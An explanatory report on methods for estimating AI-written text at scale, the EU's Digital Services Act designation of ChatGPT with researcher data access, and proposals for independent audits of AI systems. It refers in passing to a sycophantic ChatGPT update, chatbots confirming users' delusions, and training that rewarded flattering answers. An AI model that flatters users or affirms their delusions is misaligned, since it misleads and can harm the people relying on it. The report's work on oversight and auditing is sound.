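Someone who only wants to know how much of a collection is AI-written doesn't need a verdict on each document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, introduced a method that treats the collection as a mixture:

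word pattern in the collection = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × AI pattern

Here α is the AI share. The human pattern comes from texts that predate chatbots, and the AI pattern comes from texts that researchers generate with a model for the same purpose.

Suppose a government publishes 10,000 press releases this year, and 5% of them contain the word "meticulous". Before chatbots, 2% did. When researchers have a chatbot write similar releases, 22% do. Then

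5% = (1 − α) × 2% + α × 22%

α = (5% − 2%) / (22% − 2%) = 15%

This is the usual correction for classifier errors, with a single word as a very crude classifier. Of the 500 releases containing "meticulous", about 330 would be written by AI and 170 by people, so accusing everyone who used the word would be wrong about a third of the time. But if the 2% and 22% are right, the 15% estimate for the whole collection would typically be off by only about one percentage point through chance.

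Liang and colleagues based their estimate on all the non-technical adjectives in peer reviews for AI conferences, since reviewers had suddenly begun using words such as "commendable" and "meticulous" far more often. No single value of α, the AI share, fits every adjective exactly, so they chose the one that made the observed sentences most probable. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that adjectives occur independently, which isn't quite true of real prose. But when they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

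"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. The same method gave 1.6% for the previous year's reviews, which predate ChatGPT. The paper found no significant increase in AI-generated text in reviews for *Nature* journals.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

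*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to institutions. By autumn 2024, AI accounted for about 24% of the text in corporate press releases on one distribution service and 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had slowed sharply after late 2023, which could mean that most willing users had already adopted AI or that text from newer models had become harder to detect.

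The choice of AI reference texts matters a great deal. Two teams that used different prompts and models estimated AI shares of 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore devised a method that needs no AI-written reference texts. They project how often people would have used a word from its trend before 2023, then assume that every AI-assisted text contains it. In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with a projected 33%:

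(50% − 33%) / (100% − 33%) ≈ 25%

Many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these", so the true share must be higher. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one word from a large set of marker words, so an estimate based on such a set should be close to the true share. That estimate reaches 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

The 89% is the share of papers with AI-assisted writing anywhere in them, whereas the 10.6% for peer reviews is a share of sentences, so the two figures are not comparable. For random 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

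Estimates can differ widely even for the same texts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives 16%, 33% and 72% for abstracts from 2026, depending on the method. The first two are lower bounds, so they don't contradict the third, but a headline quoting only one of them would be misleading.

For the largest recent estimate, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for errors by language, length and type of site. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On .gov sites, the share rose from 2.5% in early 2024 to 5.8%, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. Growth across the web has nearly doubled since January 2025, to 8.1 percentage points a year. This suggests that the slowdown among press releases in 2024 did not reflect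 a general limit on adoption.

### What companies disclose about AI

Researchers can also study what institutions write about AI, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. Its software extracted 24,189 passages containing a term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning" or the name of an AI product.

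Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage. "Adoption" marks passages about the company's own use of AI, "risk" marks possible downsides that the company attributes to AI, "vendor" marks references to an outside supplier, and "harm" marks specific incidents that AI has already caused. The remaining labels are for vague mentions of AI and passages that are not about AI.

A second round sorts risks into ten categories, including cybersecurity, regulation and effects on the workforce, and rates how substantive each passage is. A statement that AI "may impact our business" is boilerplate. To count as substantive, a passage must describe a specific mechanism and a concrete response, such as spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a given date.

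| Share of annual reports with | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI | 19.8% | 36.8% | 65.5% |
| AI adoption | 13.8% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| AI risk | 2.8% | 9.8% | 41.2% |
| Substantive disclosure of AI risk | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| An AI vendor | 3.1% | 7.5% | 19.2% |

Competitive risks were the most common category in 2025 and appeared in 27.4% of reports, followed by cybersecurity at 25.7%. Companies named Microsoft as a supplier in 98 reports, about twice as many as named Google.

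To validate the labels, one person classified 474 passages from 15 companies. Gemini found 97% of the adoption and risk passages. But only 57% of the passages it labelled as adoption described adoption, compared with 82% for risk, so the published levels of adoption may be too high. Labels for the ten risk categories are even less reliable, and Gemini's overlapped with the person's by about a third on average. The person also reconsidered every disagreement with Gemini, but not the passages on which they agreed, where both might have been wrong. This probably makes Gemini look more accurate than it is.

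The harm label performed worst. Gemini applied it to 40 of the validation passages and was wrong every time. It applied the label to only nine of the 24,189 passages in the full set, so the validation results may come from a different version of the classifier. Jaworski and Sutton read all nine passages and found that five of them, from four reports, described real incidents.

Companies almost certainly experienced more incidents than that, but had little reason to describe them to shareholders. The same problem affects the other labels. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. This is probably because AIM has lighter governance rules and its companies have fewer people to write about risk, not because they face only a ninth of the risk. Among data infrastructure companies, 55%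 of reports disclosed adoption but only 10% mentioned risk, although there were just 20 such reports.

A change in vocabulary can also look like a change in use. "Data analytics" isn't on the list of search terms, so a company that called its software "data analytics" in 2020 and called the same software "AI" in 2025 would appear to be a new adopter. Well-informed companies may stay vague to avoid legal liability. The rise in risk mentions shows that boards now consider AI worth mentioning, but it is much weaker evidence of how exposed their companies are.

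### Edited text, newer models and borrowed vocabulary

Whether a document counts as AI-written depends partly on how much AI editing the measure allows. In the peer-review study, the estimate barely changed when ChatGPT corrected grammar, but text that ChatGPT had expanded from a person's outline into full paragraphs counted as AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detect 97% of fully AI-generated texts. When AI had rewritten or polished a person's text, Claude Fable 5.2, the best model tested on such texts, recognised AI prose only 81% of the time. Some of those texts had hardly changed, with AI altering a median of 2% of the words in the lightest version of one benchmark.

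Newer models can make a mixture estimate fall while AI use rises. Suppose the true share of AI-written press releases grows from 15% to 40%, but the latest chatbots use "meticulous" in only 8% of releases instead of 22%. The word would then appear in 4.4% of all releases:

60% × 2% + 40% × 8% = 4.4%

Researchers who still assumed 22% would estimate an AI share of 12%. This is a realistic worry because the Korean study found that marker words change with each generation of models. Monitors need to keep generating new reference texts, ideally with the models that officials use.

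People's own writing also changes. If officials who never use AI pick up "meticulous" from reading AI text, and their rate rises from 2% to 3%, the true AI share in the original example is 10.5%, not the estimated 15%. If they avoid the word so they don't sound like a chatbot, the estimate is too low. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence of both habits and don't know which is stronger, though they expect both to matter less than direct use of AI.

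Groups also used words at different rates before chatbots existed. If one ministry had always used "meticulous" in 4% of its releases, applying the government-wide baseline of 2% would greatly overstate its use of AI. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in academic writing by estimating each group's AI share twice, once with a shared baseline and once with a baseline from the group's own country and field.

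A single marker is especially vulnerable to such changes. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em-dashes became more frequent in US congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025. AI is a plausible cause, but so is a new style guide in a few offices that issue many releases.

### False accusations

The best detectors now rarely mistake human-written English for AI text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram's maker, but the data come from public benchmarks. The tests covered only English, so they don't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag the Chinese government documents.

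How reliable a flag is also depends on how common AI writing is. Suvanto and colleagues ran a second version of their detector that flags a text if any one paragraph looks AI-written. It flagged 2.4% of British statements in 2021 and 3.5% in 2022. Nearly all of those statements were from before ChatGPT, so the flags were probably mistakes. In 2023 it flagged 4.4%, and at least half of those flags were probably wrong. By early 2026 the same detector flagged 15.5%, of which at most about a fifth were probably wrong. A minister whose statement was flagged in 2023 would therefore have had much stronger grounds to dispute it than one flagged in 2026.

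Detectors can also disagree about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a rival detector, GPTZero, to check 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written.

Such disagreements can affect someone's reputation. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating a score as proof of authorship. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise recommend reporting overall trends instead of confident claims about single documents. But their appendix includes high-scoring *Military Review* essays with the authors' names, so readers can easily draw the conclusions the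 pair warn against.

### From AI-written text to AI-influenced decisions

A ministry's score on a detector of AI-written text can overstate AI's influence on its decisions or miss it altogether. If an official decides to refuse a permit and then has a chatbot write the refusal letter, the detector would flag the letter even though AI had no effect on the decision. Another official might ask a chatbot whether to refuse, follow its advice, and write the letter himself. AI would then have decided the case without leaving a trace in the wording.

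The vocabulary evidence has the same limit. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that AI has changed the use of just over a thousand words, a tiny part of the vocabulary in scientific papers. A small change in wording could accompany a large change in what scientists choose to study, or no change at all.

Some detectors now try to identify whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested this by having people write 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines. On texts of this kind, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. But a decision to approve or refuse a permit gives a detector only one choice to examine, rather than the many distinctive choices in a story outline. Even if a detector could tell that a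 policy idea came from a chatbot, the official might have thought of it anyway.

Peer review offers some evidence closer to real decisions, because editors and conference organisers use reviews to choose papers. In the 2024 study, the estimated AI share was higher among reviews that closely resembled the other reviews of the same paper. This could mean that AI makes reviewers' judgments more alike. But the share was also higher among reviewers who submitted just before the deadline or were less confident, and they might have written generic reviews even without AI.

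An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A benefits agency introducing an AI assistant could give it first to a random half of its caseworkers, then compare how often the two groups approve similar claims and how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal. This would require the agency's cooperation but not the AI provider's. If an agency refuses, outsiders can still use a rising score to choose which offices to investigate through interviews and procurement records, as Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest.

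## ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, regulates social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online services. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under these rules as a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The designation will let regulators and approved researchers demand records that OpenAI could previously withhold.

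### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA requires search engines to report their EU user numbers every six months. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, a company spokesperson confirmed in a report cited by PYMNTS, a payments news site. In late April 2026, OpenAI reported 159.1 million users, up from 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) says the Commission was still assessing the service at that time. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure as 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, over four times the threshold.

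The harder question was whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a law firm's summary, quotes the legal definition of a search engine as a service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and "returns results in any format". Under that wording, a written answer can be a search result. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it qualifies as a search engine.

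*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) reports that Joan Barata, a law professor, has doubts about this approach. He said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that helping someone search is different from writing an elaborate answer. That difference is hard to maintain now that Google and Bing also show AI-written answers and are still search engines under the DSA. His first point remains a serious problem, because people use ChatGPT for many things that don't involve the web.

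Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, favour a much broader reading. They argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from its training, since it serves the same need for information. They also consider it partly an online platform, the DSA's category for services that store users' content and make it available to the public. Paying users can publish "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with instructions and files they have added, for any registered user to find. The argument about custom GPTs is the stronger of the two, because these are content that users share with the public. The search engine argument is weaker because ChatGPT doesn't search any websites when it answers from its training, and the DSA counts someone as a search engine's user only if they see information the engine has indexed.

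The platform label might have suited OpenAI. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) notes that platforms enjoy "safe harbour", meaning they generally aren't liable for what their users post. Applying this to ChatGPT would imply that its answers are somebody else's content, although OpenAI's own model writes them. The search label doesn't fully settle the matter, since Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines and platforms both belong to the broader legal category of hosting services.

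### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the DSA's stricter rules, and the Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027". As of early December 2026, ChatGPT is therefore still subject only to the DSA's general rules for search engines. After the deadline, the Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the stricter rules.

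Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, which in the DSA are risks to society from a very large service. They include harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and people's mental wellbeing. The company must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to assess the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it. But it would first have had to recognise that a change to the model's personality could have a critical impact, and the update had looked like an improvement in OpenAI's tests. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, notes that AI products change faster than most online services and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them.

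Under Article 35, OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. Researchers can request data to test whether these measures work, such as data on what teenagers do after ChatGPT reminds them to take a break.

Article 37 requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, including whether its risk assessment was adequate, but they don't have to measure how ChatGPT affects people. Under Article 42, OpenAI must publish the risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. If OpenAI completes its first assessment in January 2027 and receives its first audit report a year later, the public may not see either document until spring 2028.

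Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The archive will show which advertisements ran, but checking OpenAI's claim would require comparing answers about the advertisers' products with and without the advertisements.

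Article 40 lets the Commission and the national regulator demand any data they need to check compliance, and require OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Under Article 40(12), researchers can also ask the company directly for data that is already public on its service, even if they don't work at a university. On a social network, this includes posts and their like counts. ChatGPT has custom GPTs but no public feed of conversations, so researchers get much less from this right. To study what ChatGPT tells people in private, they need the separate route for "vetted researchers".

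### One request, from application to data

Suppose a political scientist at a French university wants to know whether ChatGPT gave voters accurate answers before France's presidential election in spring 2027. She asks for a random sample of 20,000 conversations in French about the election, with the sources ChatGPT cited, and for OpenAI's log of changes to the model during the campaign. If ChatGPT misstated the voting rules in one conversation in 200, her sample would contain about 100 such conversations, enough to study what goes wrong.

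Her request for the log has some support in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for vetted access. Its examples of data that researchers can request include the results of A/B tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but Morel can also ask for data that isn't in it.

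A researcher applies for data access through an online portal. Because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision. Its guide for applicants, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, encourages researchers based in the EU to apply through their own national regulator. In France that is Arcom, which makes an initial assessment and sends it to Coimisiún na Meán.

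Article 40, whose text is in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets seven conditions. Morel must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose her funding;
- show that she can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that she needs this data, for this period, to answer her question;
- use it only to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
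- publish her results free of charge.

If she meets them all, Coimisiún na Meán sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access. OpenAI can ask for changes on only two grounds. The first is that it doesn't have the data. This could be true of some conversations, because OpenAI keeps "temporary chats" for 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. If Morel applied in January and the regulator took until April to decide, January's temporary chats would be gone.

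The second ground is that access would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information, such as trade secrets. OpenAI might object that the log reveals how it trains its models. It would then have to propose an alternative, such as a dated list of changes with a short description of each. Under the Commission's rules, commercial concerns can justify more secure access but don't automatically justify a refusal.

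If OpenAI disagrees with the regulator's decision on its objection, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part. The table shows how long the process could take if each step used all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Coimisiún na Meán decides on the application | 80 working days | 16 weeks |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days | 18 weeks |
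| Coimisiún na Meán rules on them | 15 days | 20 weeks |
| OpenAI requests mediation | 5 working days | 21 weeks |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 weeks |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 weeks |

If Morel applied on 4 January 2027, the first decision could come in late April, after the first round of voting, and the mediation could last until late August. The regulator can also extend the first step, and OpenAI can go to court. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal as soon as the request arrives. Morel's findings would therefore come too late for this election, though they could improve ChatGPT's answers at the next one.

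### Sharing private chats lawfully

Morel's sample would contain a lot of data about political opinions, which the GDPR specially protects, but she would not necessarily need each user's consent. Under the Commission's rules, a reasoned request legally obliges OpenAI to share the data, including sensitive data. Morel needs her own legal basis, which can be a task in the public interest or scientific research, and she must show that she has assessed the risks to the people concerned.

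The law therefore permits access to private chats in principle, but it is less clear how much of a chat a researcher may see. A user who asks about a candidate's tax policy may also mention her own salary and divorce. Removing her name might not protect her, and removing everything she wrote, though safer, would often make it impossible to judge ChatGPT's answer. Without her messages, for example, a researcher could not tell whether "Yes, you should vote for her" was flattery or a fair summary of what the user had just said.

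One compromise is a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. The operator logs everything they access. The Commission's rules require the operator to provide enough computing power, and the company can't restrict which analytical tools the researchers use. Morel could run her own classifier there and check its mistakes by reading conversations, which the outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot could not do. Strangers would still be reading chats that users thought were private.

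### Conversations that involve no search

It is also unclear whether the new duties cover all of ChatGPT or only its search function. According to Stan, Politico found that the designation leaves most conversation uncovered. A request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about which of them to vote for may not. MLex, a legal news service, reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

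*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) sets out the case for reading the designation broadly. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission told Jahangir in 2025 that a language model could fall under the DSA if it was part of a designated service.

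The Commission set a precedent for a narrower reading when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. But a message on Snapchat comes from another user, whereas OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers both with and without search, and usually determines whether to search. Suppose a voter asks who is standing, which triggers a search, and then asks who would be best for nurses, which doesn't. On the narrower reading, the DSA covers only the first answer, although the second is more likely to influence her vote. OpenAI could also change how much of ChatGPT the law covers by making the model search more or less often.

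Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts, so the narrow reading would exclude over half. The excluded prompts would probably include many of the conversations that have caused the most concern, in which people confide in ChatGPT, ask it to settle personal decisions or have it confirm a delusion. The duty to assess risks to mental wellbeing would mean little if it applied only to web searches. The broad reading is therefore more sensible as policy, but the Commission has yet to apply it to ChatGPT, and a court might reject it.

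### The record with social media

Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever access platforms chose to offer (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Twitter, now called X, stopped giving academics free access to its data in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

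Researchers' legal right to data has not made companies share it quickly. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* gives three grounds: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising archive, and failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission has also reached preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. This data included basic information such as the numbers of likes and reposts. OpenAI may well resist sharing private conversations if other companies resist sharing data that is already public.

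The vetted route is newer, and its application portal opened only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. One team of researchers, including two who had taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access, applied for TikTok data on the day it opened. They received a refusal on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, and describe the experience in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Their application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the regulator wanted more detail on the researchers' independence from commercial interests and more proof that they could keep the data secure. Strict checks are reasonable for sensitive data, but if experienced applicants fail most of them, many others probably will too.

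Researchers had submitted 49 applications for data access to national regulators by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026). That is about seven a month across the EU, although 116 researchers had answered a Coimisiún na Meán survey about their needs the year before. Most applicants wanted social media data, but Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* adds that AI features were among the subjects they wanted to study. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warned of legal, technical and organisational barriers to such research.

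Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm the media by reducing visits to news sites. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The case is encouraging because it shows that researchers can use this route to study an AI product, and someone might ask a very similar question about ChatGPT. However, a study of clicks needs much less private information than a study of conversations.

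The speed of the Commission's investigations may matter more than the size of its fines. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that investigations under the DSA typically take 18 to 24 months. If OpenAI wrongly withheld data in January 2027 and the Commission began investigating immediately, a decision might come between July 2028 and January 2029, after ChatGPT had gone through many updates.

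### Costs and benefits

The Verfassungsblog article supports the designation but also considers its costs. It cites estimates of compliance costs for one large platform that range from $150 million (a research centre linked to a technology trade association) to €260 million a year (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). Even the higher figure would be only about €1.40 a year per EU user of ChatGPT's search. The article also raises the concern that such costs discourage new competitors, citing a study in which the GDPR reduced small technology firms' profits more than those of large ones. But the GDPR applies to firms of every size, whereas the DSA's strictest rules would not apply to a new chatbot until it reached 45 million EU users.

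Lemoine told Jahangir that Europeans could also get new features later if companies don't plan for the required risk assessments in advance. Users lose out when a useful feature is delayed, though a few weeks' delay to the sycophantic update would have done them little harm.

Politics could also affect enforcement. The Verfassungsblog article reports that the United States regards EU technology rules as discriminatory and has barred some of the officials involved from entering the country. The Commission both negotiates trade with the United States and decides whether to fine American companies under the DSA, so it could treat a company leniently to protect a trade deal. The article suggests that an independent enforcement body might reduce this risk.

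Supporters mainly value that the duties are binding. Mathias Vermeulen told Jahangir that AI companies are used to voluntary safety frameworks and self-defined benchmarks, and that tests for bias would not be enough to comply with the DSA. A company can end a voluntary research programme after an embarrassing result, but under the DSA only the regulator can withdraw a vetted researcher's access.

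Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, raised the possibility that Article 40 could give researchers access to training data or even model weights if they needed them to identify a systemic risk. OpenAI would almost certainly object that these are trade secrets. Records of what ChatGPT told people would be more useful for answering most questions about its influence.

### The AI Act and chatbots outside the designation

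OpenAI also has duties under the EU's AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the AI Act, unlike in the DSA, "systemic risk" means a risk that comes from a model's advanced capabilities, such as harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

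Critics of the designation object that OpenAI will have to assess some of the same risks under both the DSA and the AI Act. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, warns that the two laws' duties don't fit together neatly and might conflict. The AI Act's preamble offers a partial solution. When a model is part of a service designated under the DSA, regulators should presume that the DSA's risk management satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. If the DSA covers only ChatGPT's searches, this presumption will save OpenAI less work, because it will still have to address the risks of ordinary conversation under the AI Act.

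The DSA and the AI Act differ most in what outsiders can obtain. Helberger notes that the AI Act gives researchers no right of access to data. Most chatbots' duties concerning effects on society come mainly from the AI Act, because the DSA's strictest rules cover a chatbot only if the Commission designates it or it is part of a designated service such as Google Search. A companion chatbot that never searches the web might not count as a search engine, however many people used it. Burges Salmon expects other assistants with web search to qualify as they grow, and the Commission has promised not to hesitate to designate them.

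Until then, researchers can demand data about ChatGPT but not about most of its rivals, which limits what they can learn even about ChatGPT. If Morel found errors in 0.5% of its answers about the election, she would want to know whether voters who used another chatbot were better informed. She could put test questions to both chatbots, but she would need the other provider's permission to compare real conversations.

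## Outside audits of proprietary systems and other routes to the data

Outside the EU, and for most chatbots inside it, researchers who want a provider's records need its permission or another way to get them. Providers have recently become more willing to give some outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. So far these arrangements mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and have little to do with how chatbots affect people's beliefs and choices.

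An audit usually checks a system's results against set criteria after release. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* distinguishes this from "assurance", which also examines how an organisation builds and runs the system, and continues throughout the system's life. An audit of ChatGPT in early April 2025 might have found nothing wrong. Assurance would also have covered whether OpenAI listened to testers' doubts about updates, and its failure to do so caused a problem later that month.

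### Who would appoint and pay the auditors

Several American states and members of Congress want this work done by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and two colleagues (2026) propose rules for IVOs in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. All four work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they could gain from a law that required it.

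Companies usually choose their evaluators and often pay them, which gives evaluators who want more work a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another.

One of their examples is an AI tutor that an education company builds on another company's model. Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay into a common fund. An oversight body would decide which IVOs were competent in education, and a separate fund administrator would compare those IVOs' plans and prices and pick one. The education company could object that the chosen IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of work whatever the findings, with no bonus for finding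 faults. If someone disputed the result, a reserve would pay for a second opinion, which neither the company nor the first IVO could block.

This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though some of the precedents are weaker than they look. Compulsory fees from American public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent. It can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay, but it does this case by case, which is much simpler than assigning auditors to a whole industry. Most of the bodies in the plan, including the fund administrator and a body to certify evaluators, don't exist yet.

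California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency designate IVOs but doesn't require any company to use one. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, but only of catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The bill would therefore not cover more diffuse harms, such as a chatbot leaving millions of people slightly worse informed.

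Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organizations (IVOs) to cover AI's effects on work, services and the people who depend on them, as well as catastrophic risks. Lawmakers would decide which uses are risky enough to need a check. One argument for starting with catastrophes is that they may be irreversible and qualified evaluators are scarce. Kalkar and colleagues reply that evaluators trained on the questions developers ask will be badly prepared to answer questions from anyone else.

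### Upstream and downstream information

An IVO would need information from at least two organisations to evaluate the tutor. The model's developer holds the "upstream" information, such as training data, test results, version histories and details of safeguards. "Downstream" information covers the tutor's use, including operating logs, complaints and records of how teachers supervise it.

Suppose parents worry that pupils who use the tutor write worse essays when they work without it. The developer's records might show that an update in March made the model more likely to write whole paragraphs, and the schools' records might show that marks for unaided essays fell in April. An IVO would need both sets of records to suspect a connection. It would also need marks from similar schools without the tutor to rule out a harder exam as the cause.

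Often nobody has collected the downstream information, even when a developer runs its own chatbot. Organisations that buy AI systems may know what happened but rarely have the technical records. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on a contractor for data from its automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency's response was late and incomplete. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make developers share upstream information with any independent verification organisation (IVO) that evaluates a product built on their model.

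The IVO would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needed before testing began, and the oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, much as under the EU's Digital Services Act, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. This is one of the best parts of the proposal, because a company could not pass by withholding records.

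To protect secrets, the oversight body would vet the IVO's staff and computer security. Staff would sign confidentiality agreements and work in systems that restrict copying. The evaluated company and the oversight body would get the full report, while a school would learn how the tutor performed with its pupils but not how the developer trained the model. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. Parents would therefore have to trust that the oversight body had read the full report carefully.

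### What each level of access can support

| Access | What an auditor gets | A claim it could support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Answers to test questions | The chatbot describes one candidate more warmly than another | How many voters ask about the candidates |
| Usage records | Conversations, dates, ratings | About one conversation in 1,000 confirms a user's delusion | What the user believed before and did afterwards |
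| Documentation | Internal tests, complaints, records of decisions | Staff had warned about flattery before the launch | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
| Model internals | Weights, training data, reward signals, hidden instructions | Training rewarded flattering answers | Whether the flattery changed anyone's mind |

For most questions about societal influence, usage records are more useful than deeper access to the model itself. Someone testing for dangerous abilities may need to examine or retrain the model, but its weights contain no record of how many people asked it for advice last week.

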